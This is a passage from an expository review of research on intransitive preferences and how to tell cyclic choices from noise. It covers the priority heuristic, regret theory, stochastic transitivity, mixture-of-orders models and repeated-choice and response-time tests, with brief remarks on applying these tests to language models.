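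The priority heuristic also fails to predict that people's choices can change when the same gambles are described differently. Michael Birnbaum offered people two urns. In one, 85 marbles paid $100 and 15 paid $50; in the other, 95 paid $100 and five paid $7. Only 20% chose the second urn, but 63% chose it when Birnbaum divided the marbles into more colours without changing any payoff or probability. The heuristic selects the first urn both times because its minimum gain is $43 higher. Brandstätter and colleagues reply that critics can always design problems that a particular model gets wrong, and that their own work avoided such selection by using large existing sets of problems.

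This reply doesn't help with Tversky's gambles, which they present as a success. The heuristic predicts nine of the ten majority choices in Tversky's averaged data, but those data come from eight people whom Tversky had selected because they showed the pattern. Only those eight of the original 18 students showed it, as did 13 of another 36 to whom Tversky gave the same gambles. The gambles are also well within the heuristic's intended range, since the highest expected value is only about a quarter above the lowest.

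Birnbaum and Gutierrez gave the gambles to hundreds of unselected people and presented each choice twice, to separate lasting preferences from random errors. Very few people showed the same intransitive cycle both times. Cycles were slightly more common when pie charts replaced numerical probabilities, as in Tversky's display, but still rare. Most of the few people who seemed intransitive also let the level of one attribute affect how much another mattered, which a lexicographic semiorder does not allow. Birnbaum (2010) ran three further tests and found few people whose choices fitted any lexicographic semiorder, whatever its order or thresholds. The most common patterns matched the predictions of the transfer-of-attention-exchange model with parameters from earlier research.

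Brandstätter and colleagues allow that individuals may differ in their thresholds and in the order of their reasons. These differences could explain why many people don't cycle, but if researchers estimate them from choices, the heuristic loses its main advantage over its rivals. On this evidence, the heuristic poorly describes how most people choose among the gambles where it most clearly predicts a cycle. People may still cycle in other ways. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, used gambles designed around a different rule, in which people choose whichever gamble is more likely to pay more, and found significant evidence of intransitive preferences in seven of 22 people, at least part of the time.

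### Similarity and additive differences

The economist Ariel Rubinstein proposed a looser rule in 1988. The agent first checks whether one gamble is better in both prize and probability. If not, it looks for an attribute on which the gambles are similar and chooses by the other. For example, it prefers a 50% chance of $2,000 to a 52% chance of $1,000, because the probabilities are similar and the prizes are not. Rubinstein did not specify what the agent chooses when neither step decides, such as when both attributes differ clearly. The model therefore permits a cycle among Tversky's gambles but does not predict one. An agent that finds neighbouring probabilities similar and neighbouring prizes different will take the larger prize in each neighbouring pair, but the model does not determine its choice between A and E. Brandstätter and colleagues regard their heuristic as a more precise version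 of the model, with thresholds in place of similarity and a fixed order of attributes.

All these rules let the agent ignore part of the information. Tversky showed that an agent can use all of it and still have cyclic preferences. In the additive-difference model, the agent prefers A to B exactly when

Σ fᵢ(uᵢ(aᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ)) > 0,

where the sum runs over attributes, uᵢ gives the value of each option on attribute i, and fᵢ turns the difference into an advantage or disadvantage. Each fᵢ is continuous and increasing, and satisfies fᵢ(−d) = −fᵢ(d). Regret theory has the same form, with states in place of attributes and p(s) · Q in place of fᵢ. The lexicographic semiorder is a limiting case in which the function for the leading attribute is zero up to the threshold and then jumps.

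Tversky proved that the number of attributes determines when such preferences are transitive:

- With one attribute, they always are.
- With two, they are transitive exactly when both attributes have the same function, apart from a change of units.
- With three or more, they are transitive exactly when every function is linear, in which case each option has its own total score.

If two attributes use the same increasing function f, then f(d₁) + f(d₂) is positive exactly when the gaps d₁ and d₂ have a positive sum. The larger gap wins whatever the curvature of f, so the agent chooses as if it were adding up values. This no longer holds with three attributes. If f squares each gap and keeps its sign, one gap of 2 outweighs two opposing gaps of 1.2, although those add up to more. Tversky's gambles have only two attributes, so a cycle among them requires differently shaped functions for probability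 and prize.

The model is compensatory, meaning that a large enough advantage on one attribute can make up for a disadvantage on another. A threshold rule is noncompensatory. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, compared the two explanations using Tversky's data and four later studies with equivalent gambles. In their compensatory model, the tendency to take the larger prize changes linearly with the number of places between the gambles. In their threshold model, it stays constant up to some distance and then jumps to another constant. The predictions for the intransitive participant described above are quite different:

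| Places apart | Observed share choosing the larger prize | Compensatory model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

This person's choices shifted gradually. Across the five studies, the data strongly supported a model with cycles for 41 of the 90 people whose full choices were available. Among those 41, the compensatory model did better for 31 and the threshold model for four, and the comparison was inconclusive for six.

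One of Tversky's results also favors a compensatory model. When he cut the steps between prizes from 25 cents to 10 and left the probabilities unchanged, the number of students showing the cyclic pattern fell from 13 to 8 out of 36. The size of those steps is irrelevant under the priority heuristic, but in a compensatory model smaller prize differences should outweigh the probabilities less often. Still, neither result rules out thresholds. The choices of a person whose threshold varied from trial to trial would also shift gradually on average, and the threshold model that Ranyard and colleagues tested gives each person a single threshold. They do not claim that their compensatory model applies beyond this set of gambles.

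### Ignoring small differences and magnifying large ones

Threshold rules produce cycles because they ignore small differences on the leading attribute, whereas regret theory produces them by giving large differences more than proportional weight. Tversky illustrates the threshold case with a buyer who plans to buy the basic model of a car for $2,089. Power steering adds only $78, a radio $47 and power brakes $64, and each seems negligible next to the price of the car. Several more extras bring the price to $2,593, and the buyer would rather have the basic car than pay $504 for the extras.

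Tversky doubts that such rules are irrational. Comparing two candidates' intelligence is easier than combining each candidate's intelligence and emotional stability into a total, and the shortcut may usually lead to the same choice. It goes wrong in his experiments because he designed the options to exploit it. He also suggests that people are more likely to score each option as a whole when they see the options one at a time, and to compare attributes when they see the attributes one at a time. If language models behave similarly, the layout of a prompt could affect whether their choices form cycles.

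The priority heuristic and regret theory also predict cycles among different sets of gambles. When separate draws settle Tversky's gambles, the regret-averse agent with utility equal to money and the signed-square Q prefers the gamble with the more likely prize in all ten pairs, so it ranks them from E down to A without a cycle. The gambles X, Y and Z form a cycle under regret theory, but the priority heuristic cannot distinguish them because they all have the same minimum, the same maximum and the same probabilities. The heuristic also predicts no cycle among the $-bet, the P-bet and the sure sum of 4. It puts the sure sum first because of its higher minimum gain, and the P-bet above the $-bet because the P-bet is more likely to win. A failure to find cycles among Tversky's gambles is therefore evidence against the priority heuristic but has little bearing on regret theory.

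## What transitivity means when choices are random

Transitivity is a condition on preferences, but experimenters observe choices, which can vary when the same pair is offered again. The intransitive participant in Tversky's experiment chose against the cycle in 15 to 25% of trials on each of its five pairs. How strongly a cycle in choices indicates intransitive preferences depends on why the choices vary. The agent may have one set of preferences and sometimes make mistakes in acting on them, or it may have several rankings and act on different ones at different times.

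### How often errors produce cycles

Suppose an agent ranks x above y and y above z, and on each pair it picks the lower-ranked option with probability e, independently of its other choices. It shows the cycle x over y, y over z, z over x if it errs only on the pair x and z, which has probability (1 − e)²e. It shows the reverse cycle if it errs only on the other two pairs, which has probability e²(1 − e). The total probability of a cycle is therefore e(1 − e). An agent whose preferences are cyclic shows a cycle if it makes no errors or errs on all three pairs, which has probability (1 − e)³ + e³.

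| Error rate e | Chance of a cycle, fixed ranking | Chance of a cycle, cyclic preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 37% |
| 0.5 (coin flips) | 25% | 25% |

At an error rate of 10%, a cyclic agent is about eight times as likely to show a cycle as an agent with a ranking. But if cyclic agents are rare, most observed cycles still result from errors. If one agent in 20 is cyclic, the other 19 produce 70% of the cycles. Repeating the choices distinguishes the two kinds of agent much better. An agent with a ranking shows the same cycle twice in a row less than 1% of the time, compared with 53% for a cyclic agent. This is why some tests present every choice twice and estimate error rates from the answers that change.

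Error rates may also differ between pairs. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives the example of a laptop buyer who chooses easily between two laptops that differ only in colour but struggles when the brand, operating system and speed all differ. Suppose the agent has a fixed ranking but errs 40% of the time on x and z, which are hard to compare, and 10% of the time on the other two pairs. The error formula in Birnbaum (2011), *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, then gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33 that its choices form a cycle. This is higher than the 0.25 for an agent that makes each choice by flipping a fair coin.

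An agent that has a fixed ranking of three options but sometimes errs at random can produce cycles that nearly all run in the same direction. Even if its error rate is 10% for every pair, one direction is nine times as common as the other. Loomes and colleagues found cycles mainly in the direction that regret theory predicts, but errors could also produce such an imbalance in a group of people with similar rankings.

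Cycle counts are also hard to interpret because a single out-of-place preference can create one cycle or many. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine an agent choosing among options numbered 0 to 101, which prefers the higher number in every pair but one. If the exception is that it prefers 0 to 2, its preferences contain one cycle of three options. If it prefers 0 to 101, they contain 100 such cycles. In both cases, reversing that one preference would restore the ranking. Counts also grow with the number of options. Suppose an agent has a ranking but chooses against it 10% of the time. Choosing once from each pair, it would produce 0.9 cyclic triples on average with five options. With 50 options, the number in each domain of Chawla and colleagues' study, it would produce 1,764.

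### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Researchers therefore restate transitivity as a condition on choice probabilities. Write P(xy) for the probability that the agent picks x over y. In a forced choice, P(yx) = 1 − P(xy). The two most common conditions apply to all options x, y and z:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if P(xy) ≥ 1/2 and P(yz) ≥ 1/2, then P(xz) ≥ 1/2.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: under the same conditions, P(xz) is at least as large as the larger of P(xy) and P(yz).

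Weak stochastic transitivity holds exactly when there is a utility function that gives x at least as high a value as y if and only if the agent picks x over y at least half the time. The condition doesn't depend on how often the agent departs from the ranking, so picking x with probability 0.51 counts the same as picking it with probability 1. Wasson and colleagues also use a stricter condition that requires the agent to follow a single ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair.

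The weak condition is harder to satisfy when there are more options. Leaving ties aside, three quarters of the possible patterns of majority choice satisfy it with three options, 120 of 1,024 with five, and only about one in 400 with seven. Satisfying it with three options is therefore little evidence of transitive preferences.

Strong stochastic transitivity is closely related to the single-scale model, in which each option has a score u and

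P(xy) = F(u(x) − u(y)),

where F is an increasing function with F(−d) = 1 − F(d). In the Bradley–Terry model, F is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where e is the mathematical constant. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, this gives P(xy) = P(yz) = 0.73 and P(xz) = 0.88. Every single-scale model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, because the gap between x and z is the sum of the other two gaps and so at least as large as either.

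The converse needs a slightly looser model and a slightly stricter condition. Si explains that strong stochastic transitivity is equivalent to a model in which the choice probability depends on the two scores but not necessarily on their difference alone. Si's version also requires P(xz) to exceed the other two probabilities when both are above one half. An agent that errs 10% of the time on every pair fails this version because it is no more accurate on the widest gap than on the narrower ones.

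Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, note that researchers who analyse paired comparisons nearly always assume a single scale and rarely check it. They propose tests for comparisons with a numerical result, such as the margin in a basketball game. Suppose x beats y by 3 points on average, y beats z by 3, and x beats z by 3. On a single scale, x would beat z by 6. Their method splits these margins into a part that scores can explain, with margins of 2, 2 and 4, and a loop in which x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x by one point each. They call such a triple cyclical even though x beats both y and z, and y beats z. Cyclical structure in this sense, which they report finding in American professional basketball, does not imply a preference cycle.

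People often violate the strong condition. According to *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* (2018), a review by Rieskamp and colleagues found plenty of evidence that they do, but little that they violate the weak condition. In one experiment that Si reanalyses, people picked KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58%, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 84%.

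### One utility per option, with unequal noise

An agent can violate strong stochastic transitivity and still have a utility for each option. In a model that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, the agent's valuation of each option is normally distributed around a fixed average, and the agent picks whichever option it values more at that moment. Suppose x, y and z have average values of 2, 1 and 0. The valuations of x and y have standard deviations of 0.5, but the agent is very unsure about z, whose valuation has a standard deviation of 5.

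If the valuations are independent, the difference between two of them is also normal, and its variance is the sum of their variances. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the choice probabilities are:

- P(xy) = Φ(1/√0.5) ≈ 0.92
- P(yz) = Φ(1/√25.25) ≈ 0.58
- P(xz) = Φ(2/√25.25) ≈ 0.65

The agent picks x over y 92% of the time but x over z only 65% of the time, even though x is further ahead of z on average. The noise around z causes this, and it violates the strong condition. The weak condition holds, because with normal noise the agent picks an option more than half the time exactly when its average value is higher. A single-scale model doesn't allow these rates, since an option with a higher score must do better against every opponent. The agent usually picks y over z, yet it picks z over x more often than it picks y over x.

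Si describes a wider class of models in which the probability depends on the utility gap divided by the difficulty of the comparison:

P(xy) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / c(x, y)).

If c can take any positive value for each pair, the model implies only weak stochastic transitivity. If c behaves like a distance, so that the difficulty of comparing x and z is at most the sum of the difficulties for x and y and for y and z, the model implies an intermediate condition called moderate stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, P(xz) is at least as large as the smaller of P(xy) and P(yz). The Thurstone example satisfies it, since P(xz) is 0.65 and the smaller of the other two is 0.58. The snack choices also satisfy it, with 0.61 and 0.58.

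The snack choices can also be explained without noise or difficulty. Si shows that four groups of people, each with a fixed ranking and no errors, would produce exactly these percentages. The largest group, 58% of the total, ranks KitKat first and Fruit Snacks last. Another 39% of people rank Fruit Snacks first.

### Choosing from several rankings

A single agent can also have several rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student who lets his adviser choose between two meeting places on campus. Two thirds of the time she picks the alumni centre over the library, two thirds of the time the library over the coffee shop, and two thirds of the time the coffee shop over the alumni centre. She picks whichever place is closer to where she is teaching that day. Her ranking is alumni centre, library, coffee shop on Mondays; library, coffee shop, alumni centre on Wednesdays; and coffee shop,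 alumni centre, library on Fridays. Each day's ranking is transitive, but her majority choices form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in 1785 for three voters with these rankings.

In the mixture-of-orders model, the agent has some probability of holding each possible ranking of the options. It always chooses according to the ranking it holds at that moment, so P(xy), the probability that it chooses x over y, is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y. A Thurstone model is a special case, since each set of momentary valuations puts the options in some order.

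The model places limits on the choice probabilities. Any ranking with x above y and y above z also has x above z. The probability that the first two both hold is at least P(xy) + P(yz) − 1, because the probability that at least one of them holds cannot exceed 1. P(xz) must be at least as large, which gives the triangle inequality:

P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1.

If an adviser picks x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time, she must therefore pick x over z at least 80% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues' story includes a second adviser with the same two 90% rates who picks x over z only 70% of the time. No schedule of teaching locations could explain her choices, although they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

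We can also see the limit by adding P(xy), P(yz) and P(zx), the probabilities of the three steps around the loop. Every ranking agrees with one or two of these steps, so the sum for any mixture of rankings lies between 1 and 2. The first adviser's sum is exactly 2, so her choices are as close to cyclic as a mixture allows.

### More than five options

For up to five options, choice probabilities fit some mixture of rankings if and only if every triple of options satisfies the triangle inequality. Doignon and Rexhep (2015), in *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes*, attribute this result to Dridi (1980), who also showed that it fails for six or more options.

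An example with six options, a₁, a₂, a₃, b₁, b₂ and b₃, shows why. The agent always picks a b over an a with a different number, and chooses between the options in every other pair with equal probability. Every triple satisfies the triangle inequality, yet no mixture of rankings produces these choice probabilities. Suppose a ranking in the mixture put a₁ above b₁ and a₂ above b₂. It would also have to put b₁ above a₂ and b₂ above a₁, because the agent always chooses that way, but then the ranking would contain a cycle. The same holds for any two numbers, so each ranking can put at most one a above the b with the same number. The probabilities of choosing a₁ over b₁, a₂ over b₂ and a₃ over b₃ can therefore add up to at most 1, but the agent's add up to 1.5. The triangle inequality doesn't rule this out because it applies to only three options at a time.

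The number of inequalities needed grows very quickly with the number of options. Doignon and Rexhep list 40 for five options, 910 for six, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight, including the requirements that no probability be negative. A full list of manageable length for any number of options would show that P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. Studies with five gambles, such as *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, can rely on the triangle inequality. Wasson and colleagues compare seven moral principles, so they had to work from the possible rankings instead.

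### Passing one test and failing the other

An agent can satisfy either weak stochastic transitivity or the mixture-of-orders model without satisfying the other. The table gives the choice probabilities of several agents.

| Agent | P(xy) | P(yz) | P(xz) | Weak | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking, 10% error | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thurstone, unequal noise | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.65 | Yes | No | Yes |
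| Fixed ranking, x and z hard to compare | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Yes | No | No |
| Three rankings in equal shares | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | No | No | Yes |
| Cyclic preferences, 10% error | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | No | No | No |
| Cyclic preferences, error of one third | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | No | No | Yes |

The third agent has a transitive ranking but fails the triangle test because it makes many errors on one pair. The fourth violates weak stochastic transitivity without ever having a cyclic preference. Neither failure alone shows that an agent's preferences are intransitive.

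Passing the triangle test doesn't show that an agent's preferences are transitive either. A cyclic agent with error rate e follows each step of its cycle with probability 1 − e, so the three probabilities sum to 3(1 − e). If e is at least one third, the sum is at most 2 and the agent passes. If e is exactly one third, its choice probabilities are identical to those of the agent with three rankings.

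With seven or more options, even a single-scale agent can fail to fit any mixture. In Si's example, the agent is almost indifferent between options one or two places apart on the scale but nearly always picks the better of two options that are further apart. In the limiting case, it picks each option half the time when the two are one or two places apart, and always picks the better one when they are further apart. If the options are numbered from 1 (the best) to 7, a mixture would have to put 3 above 1 in half of its rankings. Since 1 is always above 4 and 5, those rankings also put 3 above 4 and 5. But 3 can be above 4 in only half of the rankings, and likewise above 5, so in the other half it is below both. Option 3 is therefore never between 4 and 5. By similar arguments, 4 is never between 3 and 5, and 5 is never between 3 and 4. This is impossible, because in any ranking one of the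 three must be between the other two.

Birnbaum argues that the underlying mistake is looking at each pair's choice proportions separately. Suppose someone makes all three choices in each of 100 sessions. In one of Birnbaum's examples, the person follows a transitive ranking in every session, using three rankings about equally often. In another, the person shows one cycle in 66 sessions and the reverse cycle in the other 34. The choice proportions are almost the same, even though every session is transitive in the first example and intransitive in the second. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, therefore rejects both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality as ways of comparing transitive and intransitive models, in favour of tests that estimate error.

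This remedy is hard to apply to a language model that receives each question in a fresh context. With the prompts held fixed, the model draws each answer independently, so answers to different questions never share a session. If the model picked one of the table's three rankings at random for each question, with equal probability, it would show a cycle in a third of all triples, again more often than coin flips would. Researchers would have only its choice probabilities as evidence, and these could not distinguish several rankings from a noisy cycle. They can still test whether a mixture of rankings fitted to some choices predicts others.

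Whether a language model passes the triangle test can also depend on its temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.8. These probabilities sum to 2.4, which exceeds the test's limit of 2, so the model fails. Doubling the temperature reduces the odds for each pair from 4:1 to 2:1, so each probability falls to two thirds and the sum to 2. The model now passes, although its majority choices still form a cycle.

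Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, found a similar effect in 20 language models choosing between gambles. As they raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, the average number of conditions in which a model's choices fitted a mixture rose from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30. The number satisfying weak stochastic transitivity did not change systematically. They attribute the rise to choice probabilities moving towards one half, not to more coherent preferences.

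### Forced choices between options the agent cannot rank

Random choices can also come from gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent cannot rank a research job, A, against a teaching job, B. Let A+ be the research job with a slightly higher salary. The agent prefers A+ to A, but the raise is too small for it to rank A+ against B. If it must choose and picks at random whenever it has no preference, it always takes A+ over A, but takes A over B half the time and B over A+ half the time. Its choices therefore form the cycle A+ over A, A over B, B over A+ a quarter of the time. They never form the reverse cycle, which would require taking A over A+.

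This agent has a single strict preference and no preference cycle. It also differs from an agent that is indifferent between A and B. If the indifferent agent's preferences are transitive, any improvement to A would make it always choose A+ over B, so it would never show a cycle.

More repetitions do not reduce the problem. If an experimenter repeats each pair an odd number of times and records the majority choice, each of the two random pairs is equally likely to go either way, so the majorities still form a cycle a quarter of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that choice probabilities near one half are especially likely to produce artificial cycles, and that tests of weak stochastic transitivity may then produce many false alarms in small samples.

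The agent's exact probabilities narrowly violate weak stochastic transitivity. It chooses A over B half the time and B over A+ half the time, but never A over A+. The violation would disappear if it chose B over A and A+ over B slightly more than half the time each. The agent passes the triangle test because a mixture of two rankings fits its choices perfectly. One ranking places B above both A+ and A, and the other places B below both.

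Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that forced choice makes it impossible to test transitivity on its own, because the agent must pick an option from every pair, so the data look complete even if its preferences aren't. The usual models also allow only strict rankings. Five options have 120 strict rankings, but more than 120,000 transitive relations if ties and incomparable pairs are allowed. An agent that fails the tests may still have transitive preferences, with some options tied or incomparable.

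If an agent picks A over B about half the time, and still picks A+, a slightly improved version of A, over B only about half the time, it is probably not indifferent between A and B. But an agent whose complete ranking changes from one occasion to the next, sometimes placing B above both A and A+ and sometimes below both, would choose with exactly the same probabilities.

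## Telling intransitive preferences from noise: tests and results on people

Researchers have three main ways to tell whether a person's cyclic choices reflect cyclic preferences. They can analyze how often the person picks each option, repeat the questions to see whether the same cycle recurs, or measure how long each choice takes. These methods rely on different assumptions about noise, and two of them can give different results for the same person.

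### Testing choice frequencies

An order-constrained test starts from inequalities that choice probabilities must satisfy if a given model is correct. For the mixture-of-orders model with up to five options, these are the triangle inequalities. Researchers observe only proportions from a limited number of trials, and these can break an inequality by chance. If the observed proportions satisfy every inequality, the model fits perfectly. If not, researchers find which of the probabilities allowed by the model make the data most likely, then measure how much worse those probabilities fit than the observed proportions do.

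Standard chi-square tables give the wrong p-values for this misfit. If the model requires P(xy) to be at most 1/2 and the true value is exactly 1/2, about half of all samples fall on the permitted side and show no misfit. The correct reference distribution is a weighted mixture of chi-square distributions, with weights that depend on the shape of the permitted region near the best-fitting point.

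In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne applied a corrected test to Tversky's gamble data. They found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity, where Tversky had counted five. Regenwetter and colleagues found over 600 citations of Tversky's paper in 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

They then tested the mixture-of-orders model on the same eight people. Six had choice proportions outside the region the model permits, but the departure was significant for only one (p = 0.01). With eight tests, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance up to 8% of the time, and Tversky had selected these people because they seemed prone to cycles. The number of violated inequalities was a poor guide to significance. One person's choices violated six of the 20 (p = 0.34), while another's violated only one (p = 0.20).

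For a cleaner test, Regenwetter and colleagues recruited 18 students without screening them. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of five gambles: Tversky's gambles with prizes in 2007 dollars, a set with equal expected values, and a set whose prizes were gift certificates for things like coffee or film rentals. Of the 54 data sets, 18 fell outside the permitted region, two of them significantly, and those two came from the same student. Testing 54 data sets at the 5% level would produce up to 2.7 false alarms on average.

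The test could have missed real cycles. In simulations, it rejected the model for 77% of 1,000 sets of choice probabilities drawn at random from outside the region the model permits. But people's choices may be very different from random draws, so this average is weak evidence of the test's power to detect someone who follows a cycle part of the time.

The researchers also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled the choices of many people and found four significant violations. They put less weight on this result because some of the original experiments let people look back at earlier answers, and the test requires independent choices.

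Bayes factors are another way to use the same inequalities. A Bayes factor compares the probabilities two models give to the data, each averaged over all the choice probabilities the model allows. A model that permits almost anything gives any particular result a low probability, so the Bayes factor favors a stricter model that fits equally well. In 2005 Iverson, Jay Myung and George Karabatsos used this approach on Tversky's data, and this time the results favored Tversky's conclusions over the alternatives. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the alternatives did not include the mixture-of-orders model.

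### Estimating error from repeated choices

Birnbaum's true-and-error model estimates the error rate from questions that people answer twice within a short session. It assumes that a person has one set of true preferences throughout the session, which may be cyclic, and answers against them with probability e, independently each time. Two answers to the same question differ when exactly one is an error, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If people change their answers to 18% of the repeated questions, then e = 0.1.

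With this error rate, one can calculate how often each kind of person shows the cycle x over y, y over z, z over x twice in a row:

- Someone who ranks x above y above z must answer the first two questions correctly both times and the third wrongly both times. The probability is 0.9⁴ × 0.1², or about 0.7%.
- Someone whose preferences form this cycle must make no errors in six choices. The probability is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

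Suppose, as before, that one person in 20 is cyclic. The other 19 produce most of the cycles that occur once, but the cyclic person produces about 80% of the cycles that occur twice.

The reversal rate also gives a quick check on raw cycle counts. If a person has a fixed ranking and the same error rate e on every pair, the chance of a cycle is e(1 − e), which is half the reversal rate.

In practice, researchers let the error rate differ between the three pairs and give a probability to each of the eight possible sets of true preferences (six rankings and two cycles). Answering three questions twice can produce 64 response patterns, and researchers fit the model to the frequencies of all of them. They then refit it without the two cycles and reject transitivity if the fit is significantly worse. The fitted probabilities are shares of the group in a study of many people, and shares of sessions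 in a study of one person over many sessions. In the one-person study, the model therefore allows for changes of mind as well as errors.

The estimates depend on the assumption that reversals are errors, so the model treats a change of mind between the two presentations as noise. It also treats a mistake as a preference if the person misreads a question the same way twice.

### Are successive choices independent?

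The order-constrained test treats a person's choices as independent and identically distributed. Under the mixture-of-orders model, this means the person draws a new ranking for every question. Birnbaum considers this unrealistic, because people tend to keep the same preferences for a while. In an experiment where 22 people answered the same questions in 30 sessions, 21 reversed more answers between sessions further apart, and the trend was significant for 15. If choices are not independent, the p-values of the order-constrained test may be wrong.

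Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that the experimenter must justify the assumption through the design. In their experiment, they put other gambles between the questions and never repeated a pair within five trials of the same set. These precautions make it harder to remember earlier answers but do not stop preferences from drifting over 818 choices. Birnbaum reanalysed the data and reported that they violated independence.

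Regenwetter, Cha, Choi and others replied in 2013. By Birnbaum's account, they defended independence as acceptable for these data, argued that the p-values of his reanalysis were unknown, and claimed that true-and-error models either assume independent responses themselves or become untestable. Birnbaum answers the objection about p-values with their own simulations, in which his test's nominal 5% level was actually 4.7%, making it slightly conservative. The true-and-error model assumes only that errors are independent. It is also testable, because the 64 frequencies leave 53 degrees of freedom after fitting, and it failed significantly for three of the 22 people. Baillon and colleagues, who used the model in their own work, also regard independence of every choice as the stronger assumption.

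### Using response times

People choose more slowly and less consistently when they like the options about equally. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses these two regularities to infer preferences without assuming a particular model of error.

In this framework, a person choosing between x and y feels a preference of some strength, positive if it favours x and negative if it favours y. The sign determines the choice, and a stronger preference produces a faster answer. The strength varies from trial to trial around a fixed average, v(x, y), whose sign is the person's true preference. This average need not be a difference between two utilities, so true preferences can be cyclic.

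Their theorem states that the person truly prefers x to y, or is indifferent, if

P(xy) · F(xy, t) ≥ P(yx) · F(yx, t) for every time t,

where F(xy, t) is the share of x choices made within time t. In other words, whatever deadline one sets, the person is at least as likely to have chosen x by then as to have chosen y. Because speed reflects strength, strong feelings for x must then be at least as common as equally strong feelings for y, at every level of strength. The average therefore cannot favour y.

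Response times add information about the adviser who picks whichever meeting place is closest. If the closest place scores 2, the next 1 and the furthest 0, she prefers the alumni centre to the library by 1 point on two days out of three, and the library by 2 points on the third. She chooses the library less often but faster, so the library is ahead at early deadlines and the condition fails. The same happens for the other two pairs. Her majority choices form a cycle, but her response times do not support the conclusion that her preferences are cyclic.

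This depends on her speed reflecting the size of the gap. If she answered equally fast every day, the condition would hold for all three pairs, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that her preferences were cyclic.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing data sets on gambles. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the other, 30 people made 200 choices each in a brain scanner. The researchers checked whether response times settled all the preferences around every possible loop of options, such as x, y, z and back to x. Response times did so for 21% of loops in the first data set and 54% in the second. On average, preferences were cyclic in 19% of the settled loops in the first data set and 14% in the second, according to the May 2024 version of the paper.

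These percentages leave out the loops that the method could not classify from response times. Among loops whose majority choices violated weak stochastic transitivity, the method confirmed 19% as genuine cycles in the first data set and 40% in the second. These confirmed cycles make up roughly 4% and 6% of all possible loops. The researchers regard their count as a lower bound, since some of the unclassified loops may also be cyclic.

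They also call their evidence conclusive, which seems too strong. The theorem applies to a person's true choice probabilities and response-time distributions, which the experiments only estimate. In one of the confirmed cycles, the person chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and the 38% chance over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, but chose the 35% chance over the 41% chance in 60%. With 20 trials per pair, that 60% is 12 choices out of 20. A fair coin comes up heads at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time.

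This cycle runs in the opposite direction to Tversky's. The person takes the likelier prize when the gambles are close together and the larger prize when they are further apart. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the same pattern as an example of the most frequent cycles in their data. The priority heuristic predicts cycles in Tversky's direction, but regret aversion can produce the reverse when a separate draw settles each gamble.

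### Testing the cycles that regret theory predicts

Loomes and colleagues tested regret theory's prediction that cycles among a $-bet, a P-bet and a safer option should run in one direction. They gave 200 people five triples each, with one question per pair. For four of the five triples, all three questions appeared on the same sheet and people could go back and change their answers, so they had a good chance to notice a cycle. At the end, each person played one of their choices, selected at random, for real money.

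Between 14% and 29% of people chose cyclically, depending on the triple. The predicted cycle was more common than its reverse in all ten triples, and the difference was significant in seven. Over the whole experiment, 98 people cycled only in the predicted direction and 19 only in the reverse.

The researchers concluded that random error could not explain this imbalance, because they expected errors to produce both cycles equally often. But when many people share a ranking, errors produce one cycle more often than the other. In the first triple, 42 of 100 people put the sure sum first, the P-bet second and the $-bet last. If someone with this ranking mistakenly chooses the $-bet over the sure sum, their choices form the predicted cycle. If all 16 predicted cycles in that triple arose this way, people with this ranking made that error 28% of the time.

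Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti repeated the experiment in 1993 and explained their results without cyclic preferences, but Regenwetter and colleagues note that this explanation required error rates above 25%. People who make that many errors should reverse more than a third of their answers when asked again. The original experiment asked each question only once, so its data cannot show how often people reverse their answers.

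The triangle inequality does not help much either in telling intransitive preferences from noise. In the first triple, 83% of people chose the P-bet over the $-bet, 67% chose the sure sum over the P-bet, and 43% chose the $-bet over the sure sum. These proportions sum to 1.93, within the limit of 2, although 16 people made the predicted cycle of choices and only two made the reverse cycle. The sum exceeds 2 in three of the other nine triples, by at most 0.09.

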